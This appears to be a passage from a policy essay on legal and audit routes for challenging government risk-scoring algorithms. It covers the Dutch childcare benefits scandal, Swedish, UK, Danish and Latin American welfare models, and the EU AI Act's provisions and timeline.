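US courts tend to treat the choice of whom to pursue as a matter for the executive. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of unapproved drugs in lethal injections. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts presumptively can't review a decision not to enforce, because an agency has to weigh its resources and priorities. A low earner whom the IRS audits therefore can't normally get a judge to order more audits of business owners. However, the Court observed that when an agency does act, it uses coercive power against someone, which gives judges something to review, so *Chaney* is a poor defence for a decision to select someone.

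*United States v. Armstrong* (1996) is a more serious obstacle. Black defendants in Los Angeles said that federal prosecutors had charged them with crack-cocaine offences because of their race. Their lawyers showed that the defendant was Black in all 24 such cases their office had closed in 1991. The Supreme Court said this was not enough even to get documents from the government. The defendants first had to produce some evidence that prosecutors had not charged similar people of other races. To win, they would have to prove discriminatory effect and purpose.

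The result is close to circular, because the best evidence about who was spared is usually in the government's files. A scoring system could make the comparison easier, because the agency has a score for everyone, including those it left alone. But a claimant still has to get those records. Some federal appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Sellers* (2018), have required less of defendants who challenge the conduct of investigators rather than prosecutors.

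The woman in the example would have an unusual advantage because the agency put disability in the formula and can't claim it did so by accident. But under *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), the Constitution generally lets government treat disabled people differently for any rational reason. The Rehabilitation Act sets a stricter rule for federal agencies' own programmes, but the Supreme Court held in *Lane v. Peña* (1996) that people can't get damages from agencies that break it.

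Immigrants face a further barrier. In *Reno v. American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee* (1999), eight people said that the government had chosen them for deportation because of their links to a Palestinian group. The Supreme Court held that a person who is in the country unlawfully generally can't raise selective enforcement as a defence to deportation, though it left open a possible exception for outrageous cases. It also applied a statute that bars most court challenges to decisions to start deportation proceedings, adjudicate them or carry out a removal order. The Court read that list narrowly, to exclude earlier steps such as opening an investigation. So the statute might not bar a challenge to ICE's use of ELITE to choose whom to look for, although the challenger would still face the other obstacles.

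One of these is finality, because the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute for suing federal agencies, usually allows a challenge only to final agency action. In *FTC v. Standard Oil Company of California* (1980), the Supreme Court held that even a formal complaint against a company was not final, despite the cost of defending against it. Opening an audit is an even earlier step. A general policy may be easier to challenge, and in 2025 a federal judge suspended the IRS's policy of sharing addresses with ICE.

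A claimant also needs standing, which requires a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Supreme Court let only the 1,853 people whose reports the company had sent to someone else seek damages for those false alerts. By that reasoning, a high score that nobody acts on may not be an injury. An investigation is easier to present as an injury, but under *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a person who has been injured can get an order against future conduct only if she is likely to suffer the same injury again. Someone the agency checks once every ten years may struggle to show that.

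Even if a person proves a violation, the finding against them may stand. Under *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984), the government can generally use unlawfully obtained evidence in deportation hearings, with a possible exception for egregious violations. By contrast, the Dutch court that ruled on DUO's checks excluded such evidence.

### European routes

In the EU, the woman could start by using her right under the GDPR to ask for her personal data, including her score, although national law may restrict the answer to protect inspections. If the SCHUFA judgment applies to her selection, she can also ask for an explanation. Data about a disability benefit reveal something about her health, so the GDPR requires the agency to have a specific legal basis for using them in a ranking.

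A person selected for a visit can complain to a data protection authority without paying a lawyer. The authority can demand documents from the agency, order it to stop and, in many countries, fine it. It normally can't award compensation, so she would have to sue for that. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that a claimant must show actual damage as well as a breach, though the damage need not be serious. Worry caused by an unlawful visit might qualify if she can prove it.

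The EU's directive on racial equality covers social benefits, but its directive on disability covers only employment. A woman whom an agency selected because of her ethnic origin could therefore rely on EU equality law, while the woman in the example would need national law or the European Convention on Human Rights. Britain's Equality Act 2010 would suit her case well, because it covers public functions and forbids unfavourable treatment because of something arising from a person's disability, unless the agency can justify it. Receiving a disability benefit plausibly counts as something arising from a disability.

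Where equality law applies, the shifting burden of proof that the claimants invoke against Cnaf makes a selection much easier to contest than it is under *Armstrong*. Claimants don't have to prove a discriminatory purpose, and group statistics can be enough to require the agency to justify itself.

Associations can often bring the case themselves. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit to act for them, and lets member states allow such groups to act without anyone's authorisation. The coalition against Cnaf and the organisations that defeated SyRI didn't need a recipient who could prove why she had been inspected. Bringing the case this way solves much of the problem of notice. But an association that gets a system stopped may win nothing for the people the system has already harmed.

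### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In Europe's most damaging case, Dutch families had lawyers and could appeal to independent judges, but still lost for years. About 583,000 households received childcare benefit when the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the scheme. The benefits division of the tax authority paid parents in advance and settled the amount later.

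From 2013 the division used a risk classification model, trained on earlier applications, to score new ones. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, and applicants without it could score higher for that reason.

Parents came under suspicion through their childminding agencies as well as through the model. Officials investigated agencies and stopped payments to their customers as a group, including hundreds of families who used one agency. Some of these parents never got a proper chance to show that their claims were genuine.

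Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves and keep proof of payment. Under the recovery rule, if a parent couldn't account for a small part of her share, the tax authority treated her as entitled to nothing and reclaimed the whole year's benefit.

A mother with childcare costs of €12,000 might receive a benefit of €10,000 and have to pay the other €2,000 herself. If she can prove that she paid €1,500 of her share, she has accounted for €11,500 of the costs. A proportionate rule would reduce her benefit to €9,583 and leave her owing €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she owed the full €10,000, or 24 times as much. The tax authority could deduct the debt from her other benefits, and it refused a normal payment plan to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence.

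### Why the courts took so long

Each parent who appealed was challenging a finding, so the judge asked whether she had paid and documented her full contribution. Often she hadn't. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, held for years that when a parent hadn't done both, the law required the tax authority to reclaim everything, and most lower courts followed that ruling.

The judges heard the parents' cases one at a time, sometimes with incomplete files from the tax authority. An appeal about one year's receipts gave a parent little chance to show that officials had singled her out, or that thousands of others were in the same position. The National Ombudsman looked at a group of families and in 2017 recommended compensation for 232 of them, but an ombudsman's recommendations don't bind the government.

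In October 2019 the Council of State changed its interpretation of the same law, holding that the tax authority could reduce a benefit in proportion to the unproven costs and had to consider the consequences for the family. Two years later, in a review of its own conduct, the Council acknowledged that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long.

Stewart's study records the scandal as a success with full access to evidence. That fairly describes how the scandal ended, but it counts one political victory and leaves out the parents' earlier defeats.

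### The regulator's findings and the resignation

In July 2020 the data protection authority found three breaches of the law. The tax authority had kept records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities without needing them, and in May 2018 still held such data on 1.4 million people. It had also used nationality in the risk model and in searches for organised fraud. The regulator found both uses discriminatory as well as unlawful. The state secretary for finance accepted the conclusions, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021).

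By then the division had already stopped using the model. According to a government letter in Officiële bekendmakingen, the official gazette, it stopped in November 2019 because it needed the staff to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints. Managers formally shut the model down in July 2020 because it didn't meet the GDPR's requirements. They approved its privacy assessment in March 2021, eight months later.

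A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned on 15 January 2021. In December 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million. According to Nextens, the regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the breaches were especially bad because citizens can't choose whether to deal with the state.

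Parents could eventually complain about their selection too, to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In September 2022 the institute found that the tax authority had selected parents of foreign origin far more often than others, so in individual complaints the authority would have to prove that it had not discriminated. The institute's rulings aren't binding, but no appeal against a debt had put that burden of proof on the authority.

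### Compensation in 2026

By the end of 2025 the government had assessed all of the more than 69,000 parents who had applied for compensation, according to another letter in Officiële bekendmakingen. Parents it recognised as victims received at least €30,000, and €40,400 on average. About 60% received the minimum, according to answers to parliament published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. The multi-year budget is €11.3 billion, according to the same answers. Payments averaging €40,400 to about 44,000 people would use less than a sixth of that, because the operation also covers debts, extra damages, payments to children and local support.

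The government chose to believe parents when the records were in doubt. It treated a parent as a victim if the tax authority had stopped her benefit without first sending a letter giving her a chance to respond. Officials warned from the start that many of these letters existed. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises reporting by the newspaper NRC, whose seven sources said that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people compensated were not victims. The Government Audit Service had confirmed earlier in the year that the records of the letters were accurate.

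If the sources are right, at least €600 million went to the wrong people. The finance ministry answered that nobody can know the number without reassessing every file. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the ministry won't ask for the money back.

The generous approach was defensible after a scandal over not believing parents, because a strict test would have turned away some real victims a second time. But NRC's sources said that the extra cases let in by a lenient test delayed help to the people who needed it most. The leniency also makes other figures hard to interpret. According to answers to parliament copied on berthub.eu, 14,805 parents failed a quick first test and later passed the full assessment. That could mean the quick test was bad, the full assessment was too lenient, or some of both.

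Parents with losses above the standard payment can claim extra damages. After an advisory committee recommended a simpler system in January 2025, the government reduced the options to two main routes with one set of standard amounts, according to the Tweede Kamer (2026). To receive a standard amount, a parent only has to make the harm plausible and doesn't have to prove it, according to a government letter on 1848.nl (2026).

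Parents can use an online portal, which can produce an offer within a month, or a foundation that listens to their story before working out the damage, which takes about three months. Four in five choose the foundation. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that the foundation was completing about 300 cases a month in September but needed to complete at least 675 a month to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. About 1,000 people had signed up but seen no further progress.

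Money also can't repair everything. Some affected families had children taken into care, and EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that the government will not, for now, carry out a promised review of all those files. Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026) says the government sent parliament a bill in October that would set clearer steps and deadlines for local support.

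On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to the children of one victim. The tax authority had reclaimed large sums from their mother for eight benefit years and deducted debts from the family's other benefits. The court found that the state had a duty to consider the children's interests and could have foreseen that the family would end up in serious financial need, although the rules it had broken protected the mother and not her children. The court has not yet set damages, and it stressed that the case was exceptional and that the ruling doesn't make the state liable to every affected child, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. On 3 December members of parliament asked the government about the ruling.

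### Harm from the ranking and harm from the rule

The ranking and the recovery rule did different kinds of harm, so the common description of the scandal as one caused by a discriminatory algorithm is partly right. Suppose the tax authority can check 400 parents from two groups of 10,000 each. In each group, 20% of those it checks can't prove €500 of their contribution, as in the example above. A biased ranking selects 100 parents from the first group and 300 from the second, while a lottery selects about 200 from each.

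| | Debts in first group | Debts in second group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased ranking, all-or-nothing rule | €200,000 | €600,000 | €800,000 |
| Lottery, all-or-nothing rule | €400,000 | €400,000 | €800,000 |
| Biased ranking, proportionate rule | €8,333 | €25,000 | €33,333 |
| Lottery, proportionate rule | €16,667 | €16,667 | €33,333 |

In this example, the ranking determines who bears the debts, and the recovery rule determines their size. A fair lottery would have ruined just as many families, though different ones. A proportionate recovery rule would have prevented nearly all of the financial damage, but the second group would still have faced three times as many checks.

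In practice, the effects were less separate. Group investigations stopped parents' benefits before anyone had made a sound finding, so suspicion alone could leave a family without money. Discrimination is also a harm in itself, even when the debt is small. Because officials identified parents in several ways, the number of victims doesn't measure the model's effect.

Dutch compensation mostly covers how parents were treated after they were selected. The main grounds are biased handling by the tax authority, the harshness of the recovery rule and wrongful accusations of intent or gross negligence. A high score from the model doesn't by itself qualify a parent. The woman with the disability benefit would have received nothing, because she had a fair hearing and her debt of €900 was correct.

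### Ministers, officials and vendors

Ministers are responsible for the choices that only they and the legislature can make, such as whether a family loses a whole year's benefit over a small gap in its receipts. They also set the budget and create the political pressure under which officials work. The Dutch cabinet accepted that responsibility unusually clearly by resigning, but the consequences for ministers were mild. An election was two months away, they stayed on as caretakers, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte led the next government. The regulator's fine was about one four-thousandth of the compensation budget, and both were paid with public money.

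Senior officials answer for the design of the ranking and for what they do when someone reports a problem. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, then a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo warning that its treatment of one group of parents was unlawful and that it should compensate them, but her superiors didn't act on it. Inspectors had less control over the ranking's design, but they could decide whether to read a parent's documents carefully.

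Personal liability is rare. Dutch prosecutors declined in January 2021 to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority's conduct. In the United States, officials usually pay damages only if they break a clearly established constitutional rule. Courts have decided so few cases about risk scores that an official can often argue that no such rule existed. This protects officials who made honest mistakes in an unsettled area, but it also makes it more important that people can sue the agency itself.

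A vendor should answer for code that doesn't do what the contract requires, accuracy claims it can't support, and known faults it didn't report. The agency should still answer for the target and cut-off it chose. European data protection law broadly follows this division. The agency that decides why and how to use the data is liable for unlawful processing, while a contractor is liable only if it breaks its own duties or departs from the agency's lawful instructions.

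Stewart lists Indiana's suit against IBM, which had automated the state's welfare applications so badly that many people wrongly lost benefits. Indiana won $78 million for breach of contract, and the money went to the state. Recipients had to bring their own case against Indiana, and in 2012 the state's highest court ruled that its notices had not explained clearly enough why it was refusing them benefits.

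## Audits and duties before deployment

Most of the challenges described so far came after an agency had investigated people. An audit can find a faulty ranking sooner, and it doesn't depend on a claimant proving that she was selected. But an "audit" can mean anything from checking which staff have a password to counting how many honest people received a visit. An agency can therefore truthfully say that its system passed an audit even if nobody has checked whether the system picks the right people.

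### What an auditor can examine

| Object of the audit | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Miscalculations, variables that shouldn't be there | Whether high scorers really have the feature sought |
| Data | False records, missing groups, doubtful labels | How much the faults change the ranking |
| Outcomes | Error rates for each group | What causes a gap |
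| Use by officials | Choices that people make after the scoring | Faults that nobody in the office can see |
| Legal basis | Missing authority, excessive use of data | A lawful system that doesn't work |

In the student-grant checks by the Dutch agency DUO, most of the disparity arose when officials chose among the high scorers, so an audit of the score alone would have missed it. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, found a similar problem in hiring. The study followed about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy through Barcelona's public job service. Men and women did about equally well overall, but for mid-salary jobs the service shortlisted women only 79% as often as men. The records included nobody aged 55 or over, although that group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. An auditor who tested only the search software would not have noticed that these people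 never reached it.

The job service used a private company's search platform, and the company didn't disclose its matching rules to the service or the auditor. The funding also limited the audit to bias and fairness, so it didn't measure privacy risks.

Who runs an audit largely determines which records the auditor can see and whether the findings are published. An agency that audits itself can see everything and decide what to publish. A firm it hires may see nearly as much, but often under a contract that lets the client decide what to publish. A national audit office can usually obtain records and publish its findings on its own authority. Journalists and campaigners control what they publish, but often can't get the records. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana,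 was refused access, and published its method and human-rights findings instead.

### Five audits compared

| System | Auditor | Access | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Dutch government algorithms | National audit office | Internal information from nine organisations | Six failed basic requirements | Government promised to fix the failings |
| Swedish parental-benefit model | Inspectorate, then journalists, then data regulator | Individual outcomes for the first two, written answers for the regulator | Model flagged women, migrants, low earners and people without degrees disproportionately | Agency withdrew the model; regulator made no ruling |
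| UK model for benefit advances | The department itself | Full | Disparities for every protected trait analysed | Department kept using the model |
| Danish benefit-fraud models | Human-rights group | Partial documentation | Mass surveillance and a risk of discrimination | Agency rejected the criticism |
| Latin American child-welfare model | Outside firm, at a funder's prompting | Broad, but confidential | Model predicted official intervention instead of harm | Report never published; system probably still in use |

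### Nine Dutch algorithms

For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, examined nine algorithms used by nine government organisations. The government had no common list of basic requirements, so the auditors used one they had written in 2021 in consultation with the organisations. Some of the algorithms did simple jobs, such as finding the right address for a traffic fine. Others partly automated decisions, such as awarding housing benefit. The auditors reported that three of the nine met all the requirements.

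The police predicted where and when incidents were likely without checking the predictions for bias. The migration directorate and the identity-data office had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity-data office couldn't verify for itself whether its software assessed passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

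In response to the findings, the state secretary for digitisation promised to tackle the shortcomings with the organisations and to tell parliament about further measures before the summer recess.

This kind of audit is good at exposing neglect and covers many systems at once. But a ranking that meets basic requirements may still find no more errors than random selection would, or may distribute its wrong selections unfairly.

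### Sweden's model and the random checks

Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency, pays parents who miss work to look after a sick child. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency began using machine learning in 2013 to score applicants and choose whom to investigate. In 2018 ISF, the inspectorate that supervises the agency, concluded that the model didn't treat applicants equally. The agency rejected that conclusion and questioned the analysis. In 2020 its own data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal.

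Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes three years of requests for records, nearly all of which the agency refused. As a test, the reporters asked for figures the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it told them these were confidential. They eventually obtained the data behind the inspectorate's study of more than 6,000 people the model had flagged in 2017. Working with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet and eight academic experts, they found that the model disproportionately selected women, migrants, low earners and people without a university education. People in these groups who had done nothing wrong were also more likely to be flagged.

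Records of flagged people can't establish that last point by themselves. For any group, the false positive rate is

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{F\,(1-P)}{N\,(1-b)}$$

where $N$ is the number of applicants, $F$ the number flagged, $P$ the precision and $b$ the base rate. The agency knows $N$ and $F$, and it learns $P$ from its investigations. It can't learn $b$ from them because of the selective labels problem. Random checks provide an estimate of $b$ for each group, and the Swedish data included some.

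Suppose 10,000 women and 10,000 men apply. Investigators find an error in 30% of the flagged files in both groups, so the model looks even-handed judged by precision alone. The agency also checks the files of 500 women and 500 men chosen at random and finds errors in 10% of each group's files.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 400 |
| Flagged, with an error | 240 | 120 |
| Flagged, without an error | 560 | 280 |
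| All applicants without an error (estimated) | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| False positive rate | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| Share of all errors found | 24% | 12% |

The model is twice as likely to flag a woman who has made no error as a man who has made none. It also misses more of the men who did make errors. Computer Weekly describes a similar pattern in a Swedish model, which was largely ineffective at finding men and rich people who had cheated.

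A small random sample gives better evidence about the burden on honest people than about who escapes detection. With 500 checks, the true base rate among women could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 13%. Across that range, the false positive rate varies only from 6.0% to 6.4%, but the share of errors found varies from 19% to 33%. Neither figure can be more accurate than the investigators' labels, and the Swedish data were already seven years old when the journalists published.

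Anders Viseth, who oversees the agency's fraud algorithm, denied wrongdoing and argued that an investigation is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. That is hard to accept, because the agency delays payments during the investigation, and some parents told the reporters that they had been left without money for essentials. The agency also said that the system complied fully with Swedish law, and that anyone entitled to a benefit would receive it whether or not the model had flagged them.

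### What closing the Swedish case left open

The data regulator, IMY, opened a case in June 2025. On 5 September the agency replied that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), a two-page decision of 18 November, closed the case because the processing IMY had meant to examine had ended.

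The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped using the model so that it could assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act. The agency did not plan to restore the model because employers now send data on absences, which it expected to be fairly accurate. This may well be an improvement, because an employer's record that a parent was at work on a day she claimed for is evidence about her in particular, although the record can still be wrong.

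Nobody has ruled on whether the model broke data-protection law during the roughly 12 years the agency used it, or whether the disparities amounted to unlawful discrimination. It is also unsettled whether a flag that delays a payment affects someone significantly enough to count as an automated decision. A parent who lost income during a needless investigation would have to argue each of these points from the beginning. The case concerned only one benefit, and no order prevents the agency from bringing the model back.

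IMY, the Swedish data protection authority, could probably have ruled on past conduct. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority in December 2021, more than a year after officials had shut down the childcare-benefit model. IMY had a fair reason to close its case, because doing so left staff free to examine systems still in use. But if regulators routinely close cases when a model is switched off, an agency can avoid an adverse ruling by switching off its model once an investigation begins.

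### The UK department's own analysis

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning to select requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, for fraud checks. In February 2024 the DWP compared the model's results across groups and found a "statistically significant" disparity in referrals and outcomes for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project obtained the analysis under freedom-of-information law.

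A referral disparity means the model sent some groups for checks more often than others. An outcome disparity presumably means the checks also had different results, such as finding nothing wrong more often in one group. "Statistically significant" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. If each group contained 100,000 claims, rates of 5.0% and 5.3% would differ significantly, and so would rates of 5% and 20%. The phrase therefore doesn't show how serious the disparity is or which groups it affects.

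The department concluded that it was reasonable and proportionate to continue, and pointed out that a person makes the final decision on each payment. Human review addresses concerns about wrongful refusals better than concerns about unequal referrals. Advances are for people who can't wait about five weeks for their first payment, so a needless check may harm them even if the caseworker then approves the claim.

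The department deserves credit for testing its model at all. It had better access than any outsider could have, so it could measure the gaps directly. But it was judging its own system, and outsiders had to ask for the result.

### Amnesty's study of Denmark

In November 2024, Amnesty International published a study of the fraud-detection tools used by Denmark's welfare agency, Udbetaling Danmark. Amnesty concluded that the tools created mass surveillance and risked discriminating against people with disabilities, racialised groups, migrants and refugees.

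Amnesty had only partial documentation of some of the agency's models. It could argue that a model built to detect ties to countries outside Europe is likely to single out migrants, but it couldn't measure how often the agency wrongly investigated them. That would have required data on individual outcomes and, ideally, random checks. A finding of risk is therefore weaker than the Swedish journalists' finding, but it is often the most an outsider can establish.

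The agency said it had a legal basis for collecting the data and rejected Amnesty's view that the system probably amounted to social scoring. The AI Act bans scoring people on their behaviour or personal traits if this leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. An agency that checks a housing claim against housing records has a good argument that the contexts are related. Whether its checks are proportionate depends largely on how often they are wrong, so it could help its case by publishing error rates for each group.

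### The audit that nobody published

In 2019 and 2020 the auditing firm Eticas examined a model that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country. The model combines 280 variables from seven administrative sources and produces monthly lists for local childhood offices in pilot municipalities, with suggested alerts for children in the top 5%. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but neither the government nor the international funder that prompted the audit has released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who work with the firm, describe the findings without naming the country or the agency, so readers have no official reply to compare with their account.

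Officials describe the system as a way to find children whose rights are at risk. Its developers considered five outcomes for the model to predict and chose entry into a programme that separates children from their families, because the model could predict that best. But a child can suffer serious abuse without coming to the agency's attention. The model therefore directs caseworkers to children who resemble the agency's past cases, and may continue to miss children the agency has always overlooked.

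The developers reported an AUC of 0.94. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen child with the target outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen child without it:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{separated}} > s_{\text{not separated}})$$

The outcome is rare, affecting about three children in 1,000, and the model detected only 73% of them at the threshold it used. The AUC doesn't depend on how common the outcome is, so the auditors aren't quite right that rarity inflates it. For the same reason, the AUC doesn't measure how likely an alert is to be correct. Among 100,000 children, 5,000 would get an alert and about 300 would later be separated from their families. The model would catch 219 of those 300, so about 4% of its alerts would be correct, even though its AUC is 0.94.

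Whether 4% is good enough depends on what an alert leads to. Offering 5,000 families help might be a sensible use of public money, but opening 5,000 investigations into whether to remove a child would be much harder to defend.

The auditors also found that predicted risk rose as parents' education and local incomes fell. Indigenous children received higher predicted risk than others, even though the developers had deliberately left out indigenous status. Children with a relative who had passed through the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely to be rated high-risk. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds and children with no information about their parents, although the developers had excluded both groups from training and testing.

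Eticas recommended telling users what the model really predicts and reporting the detection rate instead of the AUC. It doesn't know whether the ministry followed any of this advice, and assumes that the system is still scoring children. Eticas has an interest in showing that audits matter. Without the report, nobody else can check its account, and nobody could check the ministry's either if it said it had fixed everything in 2020.

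### The EU's ban on some crime prediction

None of these five audits was required before officials began using the system. The EU's AI Act will require some checks in advance. Its original text, in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), covers software that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions or recommendations. Systems that only carry out rules written by people fall outside the Act. It would therefore probably not cover DUO's hand-written score, but it would cover Rotterdam's trained welfare model.

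The Act bans using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment relies solely on profiling or personality traits. Profiling means evaluating someone through automated processing of their personal data. The ban doesn't cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

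The scope of the EU ban depends largely on the word "solely". Chicago's list scored people on age, arrests and being a victim of violence, which looks close to what the EU wanted to ban. An old arrest is linked to an old crime and is little evidence of whether the person is involved in a new one, though a police force might argue that the arrest is still an objective fact linked to crime. If the force started from a witness's report and used software to help assess it, the ban would probably not apply. The ban also covers only criminal offences, so it doesn't stop a benefits agency from predicting honest mistakes.

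### Which rankings are high-risk

The Act permits other sensitive uses but classes them as high-risk, which brings extra duties. The relevant categories are:

- **Benefits:** systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.
- **Policing:** systems that assess someone's risk of offending without relying solely on profiling, that assess the risk of becoming a victim, or that profile people during an investigation.
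- **Migration:** systems that assess risks posed by people who have entered or want to enter, help to examine asylum, visa or residence applications, or identify people.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat software that flags benefit applications for investigation as high-risk even if a caseworker then takes over, contrary to what agencies often argue. The draft's reason is that a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or suspension. Real human involvement can take a system outside the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, but the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and having it doesn't remove them from the category. The Act exempts systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, as personal risk scoring nearly always does.

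The guidelines are still a draft. The policing category leaves out forecasts about places if they use no personal data, so the Dutch police forecasts that the Netherlands Court of Audit criticised for lacking bias checks might not be high-risk.

In immigration, a score used to choose whom to deport would probably count, since the category includes risks from people who have already entered the country. It is less clear whether software that only shows officers where people live would count.

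The AI Act is more lenient toward tax authorities. Under a recital reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, AI used in their administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law-enforcement AI. The benefits category may not cover it either, because the European Commission says in its draft that tax remission is not a benefit. If regulators treated a wage credit as tax relief, a European counterpart of the IRS's system for auditing low earners could avoid the high-risk duties, even though a benefits agency using almost the same model would have to meet them all. The Dutch childcare model would probably be high-risk even though the tax authority ran it, because childcare support is a benefit.

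It makes sense to distinguish administrative checks from criminal investigations, but a delayed payment affects a family in much the same way whether the agency responsible handles taxes or benefits.

### Assessing rights before first use

Before a public authority first uses a high-risk system in these categories, it will have to assess the impact on fundamental rights. The assessment must cover:

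1. how the authority will use the system, for how long and how often;
2. which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what specific harms they face;
3. how humans will oversee it;
4. what the authority will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The authority must notify the regulator of the results but doesn't need its approval. A summary goes into an EU database, although police and migration authorities use a section that is closed to the public. Amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) let an authority refer to or include parts of its existing data-protection assessment instead of writing them again.

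A careful assessment would have forced DUO to explain its criteria before using them for 11 years. But an authority writes the assessment before it has results from real use. Amsterdam corrected the known bias in its welfare model before the pilot, and the pilot then showed bias in other directions. An authority therefore still needs to measure who gets selected once the system is running.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision that affects them relied on the output of a high-risk system. They can ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, but it must have legal or similarly significant effects, so an agency could argue, as Cnaf does in France, that choosing someone for a check isn't a decision.

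### What applies in December 2026

The EU planned to apply the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 it postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had been published by then.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
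|---|---|
| Ban on some individual crime prediction, and on social scoring | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Permission to use sensitive data to test for bias | In force since 27 July 2026 |
| Right to an explanation | Formally in force since 2 August 2026, but of little use yet |
| Duties on data quality, accuracy and human oversight for these high-risk uses | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Rights-impact assessment | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
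| Full compliance for public authorities' existing high-risk systems | Due by 2 August 2030 |

The EU didn't postpone the right to an explanation, but that right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A benefit recipient who asked for an explanation now would probably have to rely on the GDPR.

The deadline for existing systems also gives agencies a perverse incentive to deploy models before the rules take effect and avoid redesigning them. An agency that starts using a model in November 2027 will have until August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the design after the rules take effect. An agency that starts a month later must comply from the beginning. Cnaf, for example, could drop the older version of its score in March 2027, as planned, and then leave the model unchanged until 2030. This would discourage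 it from fixing faults that require a new design.

Agencies often say that they can't test for ethnic bias because they may not process data on ethnic origin. An amendment to European Union law now lets them process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that no other data would work and that they delete the sensitive data afterwards. This could help auditors immediately, but the amendment doesn't oblige agencies to test for bias. It also forbids giving other parties access to the data, so an outside auditor may have to ask the agency to do the calculations, as the journalists did in Amsterdam.

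### What makes an audit change a system

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that audits produce accountability more through publication than through regulation. The child-welfare case supports them, since no minister had to answer unpublished findings. But publication seems to help mainly when somebody can impose consequences. The Swedish agency kept its model for seven years after the inspectorate's report, and the DWP kept using its model after its own analysis became public.

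In Buenos Aires, a court was able to have a facial-recognition system's records examined and rule against the system without the operator's consent. Campaign groups had challenged the system, which the law allowed only for finding fugitives. Court-appointed experts found that officials had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional in 2022.

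A legal duty to commission audits can achieve little. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Galdón-Clavell cites research by Wright and colleagues in which only 5% of the employers covered had posted an audit, and 96% of the published audits reported passing results. The tools may be that good, but employers also have a reason not to publish bad results.

It is often hard to tell whether an audit caused a change. Chicago's police abandoned their list before the inspector general's review came out. In Sweden, the journalists' findings, the regulator's questions, the AI Act and the new employer data all came within about a year. If the agency's explanation is right, the AI Act had an effect before its main duties applied.

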